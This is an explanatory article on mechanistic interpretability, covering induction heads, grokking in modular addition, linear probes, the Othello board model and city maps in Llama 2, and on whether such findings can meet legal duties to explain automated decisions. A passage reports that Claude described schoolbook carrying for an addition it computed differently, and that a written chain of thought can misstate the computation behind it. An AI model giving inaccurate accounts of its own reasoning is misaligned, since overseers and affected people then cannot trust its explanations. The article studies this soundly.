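# What Interpretability Finds Inside Large Language Models, and Whether It Can Meet Legal Duties to Explain

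## Language models, structure that nobody designed, and duties to explain

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Nobody writes down the procedures that the finished model uses to add two numbers, find a rhyme or recall the capital of Texas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those procedures by studying how the model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

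Organisations use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a public benefit, and European and American laws require some of them to explain the result. Interpretability research is relevant to these duties when the system is a language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of mortgage assessment, where he said the law requires decisions to be explainable, so the inability to see inside a model is a legal barrier to using it. Whether interpretability research could remove that barrier depends on how reliable its findings are and on what each law requires someone to explain, which may be much less than the whole computation.

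### From text to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a table called the embedding matrix. Most current language models then process these vectors with a transformer, a stack of layers that have the same layout but different weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

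The usual way to picture the computation comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

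hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the contributions of the layer's attention heads and feed-forward network. The vector hₗ has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The numbers a model computes this way for a given text are called its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

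Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current residual stream. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is". A head working at "cabinet" could help by giving most of its weight to "keys" and carrying over the information that the subject is plural. Elhage and colleagues point out that different sets of learned parameters determine where a head takes information from and what it carries, so researchers can study the two separately.

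The feed-forward network consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by its own list of input weights, passes the total through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector supplies the information associated with it. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. With dozens of layers, many components share the stream's limited number of dimensions, which is one reason the stream is hard to interpret.

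After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a long answer through many such runs, and it produces any explanation of its own answer the same way.

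All this addition makes a model easier to analyze. If we treat the final rescaling as fixed, the score of a candidate token is a sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward network. A researcher can then see how much a given head raised or lowered the score of "are". The figure covers only the head's direct effect. A head in layer 3 also changes the input of every later layer, and tracing those indirect effects takes far more work.

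### What training specifies and what it leaves open

People design the architecture, including the number of layers and heads and the rule that each layer adds to the stream, but they do not design the content of the weights. The first and longest stage of training scores only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the process over a very large amount of text. The calculation contains no term for a head that copies or a neuron that detects plurals. Later stages use other signals, such as people's ratings of whole answers, but these too usually score the model's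 output.

So if researchers find such a mechanism in the finished model, training produced it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Amodei, quoting Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, says these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the trellis and the species but cannot determine the plant's exact shape.

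This opacity is different from secrecy, because a developer can inspect every weight and activation and still not know what computation they amount to. A court or regulator that ordered full disclosure of a model would receive the numbers, but someone would still have to produce an explanation from them.

Here, calling a structure "emergent" means only that training produced it and nobody wrote it in. In a better-known use of the word, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci, collects this and several rival definitions, including one that equates emergence with the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The standard illustration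 is three-digit addition, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, takes from that survey. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

How sudden that jump is depends partly on the measure. If a sum counts as right only when all three digits of the answer are right, and errors in the digits are independent, the three scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. These rise fairly evenly with model size on a logarithmic scale. More generally, a follow-up study by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that some supposedly emergent abilities improved continuously under a more continuous measure. Other researchers doubt that this holds for all of them. The dispute can stay open here, because a benchmark curve of either shape doesn't show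 the mechanism. A model could acquire an addition circuit gradually, or its score could rise suddenly with no reorganisation inside.

Krakauer and colleagues define "emergence" more strictly. They want to reserve the word for cases where a model performs a task by means of a new, compressed internal description, much as fluid dynamics replaces the positions of countless molecules with a few bulk quantities. They also doubt that the word fits where training has in effect programmed a property into the weights one by one. One case they accept is a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, whose internal encoding changed in kind as its performance improved. Among language models, they discuss a possible example, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. But Krakauer and colleagues report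 a rival interpretation, that the "board" is a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and they consider the evidence that the model uses the representation too weak to be certain. The weaker definition avoids the dispute over the word, but researchers still need evidence that the model uses a representation, because a pattern in the activations may match something in the world without affecting the output.

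To test whether a model uses a piece of internal activity, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of each of the three usual methods. Ablation removes a piece of activity. When the researchers subtracted the concept "rabbit" while Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the line ended in "habit" instead. Patching replaces a piece of activity with activity from a different input. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the researchers replaced the concept "Texas" with "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Steering adds activity that was not there. When the researchers added the concept "green" while Claude was completing the same couplet, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

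### Four kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" is ambiguous. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) adopts a definition that suits legal settings, in which an explanation answers a stated or implied question in a way that helps its audience understand. Explanations of AI systems give four kinds of answer, depending on the question.

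The oldest of these approaches in common use assigns a score to each factor in the input, usually by one of two methods, SHAP or LIME. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For example, an email filter might give a message a 20% chance of being spam if it has neither a link nor an unknown sender, 50% with the link alone, 30% with the unknown sender alone, and 80% with both. The link adds 30 points if counted first and 50 if counted second, so its score is the average, 40. The same calculation gives the unknown sender 20, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 20% to 80%. LIME makes many random variations of the input and records the system's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results near the original case, and the model's weights serve as the explanation.

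Much of the appeal of both methods is that they don't require access to the inside of the system, but they depend on choices that readers of the scores rarely see. SHAP needs a stand-in for a "missing" factor, and its practical versions often assume that factors vary independently. LIME uses random variations, so a second run can give a different explanation. For this reason, Sovrano and colleagues rate its stability 1 out of 5, against 4 for SHAP, though these scores are expert judgements of how the methods compare, not measurements. Both methods are harder to apply to text, where the factors are tokens. Deleting some tokens leaves sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional token, so an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that SHAP, among other methods, can be unreliable in realistic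 settings for predicting what the model would do if the input changed.

A counterfactual explanation serves that last purpose by stating what change in the input would have changed the outcome. If the email filter blocks anything above 60%, the message would have got through without the link, at 30%, or from a known sender, at 50%. The link has twice the score of the sender, yet changing either one is enough, so a person can get quite different advice from the two kinds of explanation. Programs that generate counterfactuals search for the smallest change that flips the result, but somebody has to choose how to measure the size of a change. The search may also treat two facts as separate when in real life they change together, and it may return a different answer each time.

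Unlike older systems, a language model offers a third possibility, which is to ask it for an explanation. The reply will be fluent and may be accurate, but the model generates it token by token, like all its text, and nothing in that process ensures that it matches the computation behind the first answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without such guidance. The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, its chain of thought, can also misdescribe the computation, though it doesn't always. The researchers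 found internal activity that matched the written steps for the square root of 0.64, but no trace of the calculation that the model claimed to have run for the cosine of a large number, and a reader could not have detected this difference from the text alone.

The fourth kind describes the internal mechanism: which components were active, what they represented and how they led to the output. Sharkey and colleagues observe that SHAP, LIME and related methods began as attempts to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the study of language models in the same way. The division has since blurred, because researchers can now use mechanistic interpretability to trace some of the steps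 behind a single answer, as in the addition example. But in March 2025 Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

### Three questions behind a duty to explain

Laws that require explanations differ in what must be explained. In *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguish how a system functions from the reasons for a specific decision, which public debate had conflated. In their example of credit scoring, a company can tell people before any decision what types of data the system considers, what the score is for and how lenders may use it. Only after a decision can it tell an applicant which facts counted in that case and how much weight each had. They wrote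 before the EU's data protection regulation applied, and their reading of it reflects that period, but the distinction is still the right place to start.

A law may require an explanation of why a person got a particular outcome, or of how the system works in general. US credit law, for example, requires specific reasons for a refusal, a duty that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses alongside its European counterparts. The credit-scoring distinction leaves out a third question, whether the system is safe to use at all. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the EU AI Act's separate rules on what a developer must document and what an affected person can demand. Safety is mostly a question for developers, professional users and the authorities that supervise them. It concerns every input the system may receive,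 including those nobody has tried, so a correct explanation of one refusal does little to answer it. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to make companies examine the inside of their models, since it was unclear what a law should require them to do. He favoured requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability in testing before release.

The four kinds of explanation do not match the three questions one to one. Sovrano and colleagues accept SHAP both for individual decisions and for the general documentation that developers must prepare in advance. They exclude LIME and counterfactuals from that documentation because both need an actual case to explain. An account of internal mechanism could in principle bear on all three questions, if it is accurate and its audience can use it.

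Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications and refuses one based on the model's output. The applicant will want an answer to the first question, while the lender and its supervisor also need answers to the other two.

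## How internal structures form during training

Researchers can answer these questions by examining a model's internals only if training has produced mechanisms orderly enough to describe. They have closely followed how two such mechanisms form. One copies from earlier text and appears early in the training of language models. The other does clock arithmetic and appears in small networks trained only on that task.

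### Induction heads

Suppose a model is processing a novel and the phrase "The Dursleys" appears for the second time. The phrase consists of four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". A model that can copy from earlier text should predict "leys" after "urs", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that do this together. At every position, the first head adds a record of the previous token to the residual stream, so the position of the first "leys" holds a record of "urs". When the model reaches "urs" again, the second head, called the "induction head", attends to positions whose record matches the current token. Here that is the first "leys", so the head raises the score of "leys" as the next token. The two heads complete any sequence of the form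 A B ... A with B. To find induction heads in a large model, Olsson and colleagues feed it a repeated sequence of random tokens and look for heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

In-context learning means that a model's predictions get better as it reads more of a text, although its weights stay the same. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in average penalty between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Because the penalty is a negative logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means a typical correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the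 same window, and the curve of the overall loss (the average penalty) showed a bump. Neither change happened in one-layer models, which have no later layer to use the first head's record.

Some predictions got worse after the window in a way that also points to copying. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted "Dursley" again.

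Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the models. They altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes an induction head possible with a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they had without the change. The researchers also removed heads from small models. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but it was harder to tell how much of it the heads accounted for, because the feed-forward layers may have processed the heads' output.

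The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and for some of these they had only about 15 snapshots of training. A more general change during the same period of training, such as learning to combine heads across layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched words between English, French and German. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from them. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

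Three years later, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a different ability that is also called in-context learning. They gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten solved examples of a task followed by a new case. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task. If researchers add that output to the model's activity, the model can often do the task without any usable examples. Removing function vector heads hurt performance far more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads scored high as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads in place. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt performance about as much as removing random heads.

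On the 2022 measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier result is therefore better supported for the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured than for learning a task from examples. The kind of task matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse at the task but stayed above chance. Removing random heads made little difference to any of the models.

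Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head across checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each size. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads at around step 16,000.

A model may also keep a mechanism while changing which attention heads perform it. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every attention head at ten points in the training of three models of roughly a billion parameters. Two-thirds of the heads that performed induction at the end already did so within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Yet of all the heads that performed induction early or at the end, only about a third did so at both points. For example, if 20 heads performed induction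 early and 12 at the end, with 8 in common, those 8 would be two-thirds of the final set but only a third of the 24 heads in total. Xu's ablations confirmed that some of the early heads had stopped contributing. A developer who documents which heads perform induction would have to check again after further training.

### Modular addition and grokking

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned.

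The embedding table places each number a on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/p. Here p is the number of hours, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The attention heads and neurons combine the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is highest, at 1, for the correct answer.

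Take 8 + 7 on the ordinary clock, with k = 1, so that each hour is worth 30°. The number 8 sits at 240° and the number 7 at 210°. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.866) for 8 and (−0.866, −0.5) for 7. The standard formulas for adding angles give:

cos(240° + 210°) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = (−0.866)(−0.5 − 0.366) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

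The second bracket in the lower line is the cosine of 210°, −0.866. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean an angle of 90°, which is the position of 3 on the circle. The calculation never subtracts 12, because going around the circle has the same effect. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and with 113 hours the gap almost disappears, since the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Using several values of k widens this gap. If we add the scores for k = 5 in the 12-hour example, 3 gets a total of 2, while its neighbours, 2 and 4, get 0 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, get 1. The 113-hour network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

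Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delays in 2022 and named them "grokking".

To check that the network used rotations, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting nearly everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in neuron activity that carried the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

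Two progress measures based on this knowledge track how the network changed during training. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rotation method develops. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
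|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network thus spent about 8,000 passes building the rotation method before its test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pulling weights towards zero. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation, so once the rotation method works, weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers that were interfering with it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without the delay.

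These measures are limited as a warning system because the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some features over others.

Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Those with ordinary attention tended to learn the "clock" method above. A network with fixed attention weights also arranged the numbers in a circle, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. For 12 + 3 it lies at 45°, on the same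 line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3. To find the answer, the network only has to identify the line, or in the paper's image, the pair of opposite pizza slices around it.

This method cannot distinguish some sums using only one circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

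The clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. A researcher who had seen the circle and tested only the clock formula might have accepted the wrong explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that would cover the different solutions, but someone who wants to know how a particular network got an answer still needs the details it leaves out.

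Grokking is also a poor guide to how language models learn numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in a model trained on ordinary text, patterns in the number representations that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers strengthened smoothly from the start of training. In transformers trained only on three-digit addition, the outcome depended on the random seed. With the same optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised.

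### What checkpoints of language models show

Studies of language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly use Pythia and a few other open families with published checkpoints. Even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 snapshots each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Its tool splits the activity in a middle layer into features, each meant to stand for one concept, and matches them across snapshots. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually. Before step 1,000, the models had mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

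Simple features tended to come first, though the link between complexity and late appearance was only moderate, with a correlation of 0.31 across a random sample of 100 features. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads earlier, at around step 1,000, but they measured where heads direct their attention, while Ge and colleagues looked for separate features in one layer. The two results may therefore describe different stages of the same development.

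Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun further back. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance on the task, and keeping only those features largely preserved it.

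In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for broader concepts in fields such as physics, law and history. They fed exam questions to 25 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and counted how many of a set of labelled concepts became active. Fewer than 3% became active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose unevenly to more than 99% by the end of training, with a fall of 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and a rise of 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Concepts from physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, while those from history, biology and chemistry showed none until about step 10,000.

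The increase with model size was even larger. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in the fully trained model with 160 million parameters, compared with about 95% in the one with 410 million.

These thresholds may reflect the method as much as the models. Sawmya and colleagues built their list of concepts from the final checkpoint of the largest model, so the method could miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint contains in a different form. Ge and colleagues found that features change direction during training, drastically at around step 1,000 and more slowly afterwards. For the comparison across sizes, Sawmya and colleagues first rotated each smaller model's activity to match the largest model's, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. An active concept also does not show that a model can answer the question. Sawmya and colleagues' study is better evidence of when a model's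 activity starts to resemble that of the finished model than of when the model acquires knowledge.

Layers also develop differently. In the smaller model that Ge and colleagues studied, most features in the first two layers were already present at random initialisation, whereas the middle layers gained most of theirs during training. Xu tracked "attention sinks", heads that give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. They appeared first in the middle or later layers and never in the first two. In the two models trained on the same collection of text, sinks became common only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads needed. In one of these models, the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, but the checkpoints were almost 150 billion tokens apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. *A Review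 of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on facts learned in continued training, in which the middle and deeper layers learned to retrieve a fact before the lower layers improved their representation of it.

Some researchers describe training as a phase change in the model's representations as a whole. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model this way. It tracks how easily the model's activity distinguishes one document from another and how many dimensions each document takes up. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found three successive phases: a warm-up, a phase in which representations spread out, and a phase in which they become more compressed. Overall measures like these can show that a model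 is reorganising without identifying the mechanism responsible.

The induction heads reported in 2022 are the clearest case of a sudden change in a model's behaviour coinciding with a change inside it. In the grokking network, the mechanism developed long before the test results improved. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that, after accuracy had levelled off, features that had detected particular tokens came to detect whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

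*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through ten checkpoints. In a short final stage of training on selected data, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice test about copying colours. According to the study, accuracy probably jumped because the selected data emphasised material similar to the tests. The study also measured how consistently the model used the same components for different examples of a task. Consistency rose on the colour test but fell on a task that requires working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

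## Internal maps and specialised regions

Besides procedures such as induction heads and clock arithmetic, models learn representations of what a text is about, such as the location of a city or the state of a game. Researchers usually look for these with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations.

### How probing works

To probe for the locations of cities, researchers run thousands of place names through a model and save the residual stream at the last token of each name. They fit a formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the saved numbers, then test it on places they left out of the fitting. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used a linear probe, whose weights W minimise

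‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the same row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, AW. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample. The weights that minimise the sum of the two terms are (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0 for one that always predicts the average.

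A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control gives each word a random tag and keeps it throughout. The tags mean nothing, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. The measure is

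selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 7 points. It is weaker evidence about the model than a probe that scores 92% and 60%, which has a selectivity of 32 points.

The control has to suit the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural comparison, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control aimed at a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles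 the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

Even a probe that passes such a control shows only that the information is present. A probe might detect an applicant's nationality in the activations of a lender's model even if nationality had no effect on the refusal. Researchers therefore follow up a probe with ablation, patching or steering.

### The Othello board

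The best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the state of one square can depend on many earlier moves. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "C5". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

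On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained the model without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might compute the board itself, which weakens this evidence. That is less likely because the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, but a trained network might still store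 the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the probe's labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the activations can stand for "black" throughout the game. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with colour labels.

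Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues used a more complicated editing method and got similar results even for boards that no legal game could produce.

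These edits are good evidence that the model uses its internal board. They partly answer Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted this, but they don't rule out that the model also uses separate rules of thumb. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such rules. From about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to combine methods.

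### Places and dates in Llama 2

The Othello model was trained only on one small game with exact rules. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps in Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They used the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, along with similar datasets for the United States, New York City and three kinds of date.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York, where most of the names were obscure. It reached 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. A nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.93.

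However, the probe might produce this map even if the model represents only which country a place is in. It could give the "France" direction a weight of 46 and the "Japan" direction a weight of 36, and every city would land near the middle latitude of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time when training the probe. The share of other places that the probe put closer to a city's true location than the city itself rose from 7% to 16%, while chance would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a map whose coordinates differ from latitude and longitude. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference.

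They also tested whether the model uses this information, but only by changing single neurons. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, one neuron tracked release dates. When the researchers held its activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a "space neuron" most damaged predictions such as "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". So some neurons that carry dates or places affect related answers, but the researchers did not test the map itself by moving a city on it and checking whether the model then gave it different neighbours.

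A model may also acquire a map as a by-product of learning which names occur together. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* observes that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. It proves that such regularities arrange the months in a circle in simple models of word meaning, and can make cities' latitude and longitude readable by a linear probe.

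### Counting characters on a curve

Code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break in such a text, a model must estimate how long the current line is, how long lines can be and whether the next word will fit. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to learn them.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers averaged the model's activity for each count of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, not a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest that the model stores it along a straight line.

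A curve in several dimensions keeps neighbouring positions apart using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, 150 positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. The model can also rotate a curve. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each value lines up with a slightly larger value on a second curve, which represents the line width. The query and key then match best when the line is almost full. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

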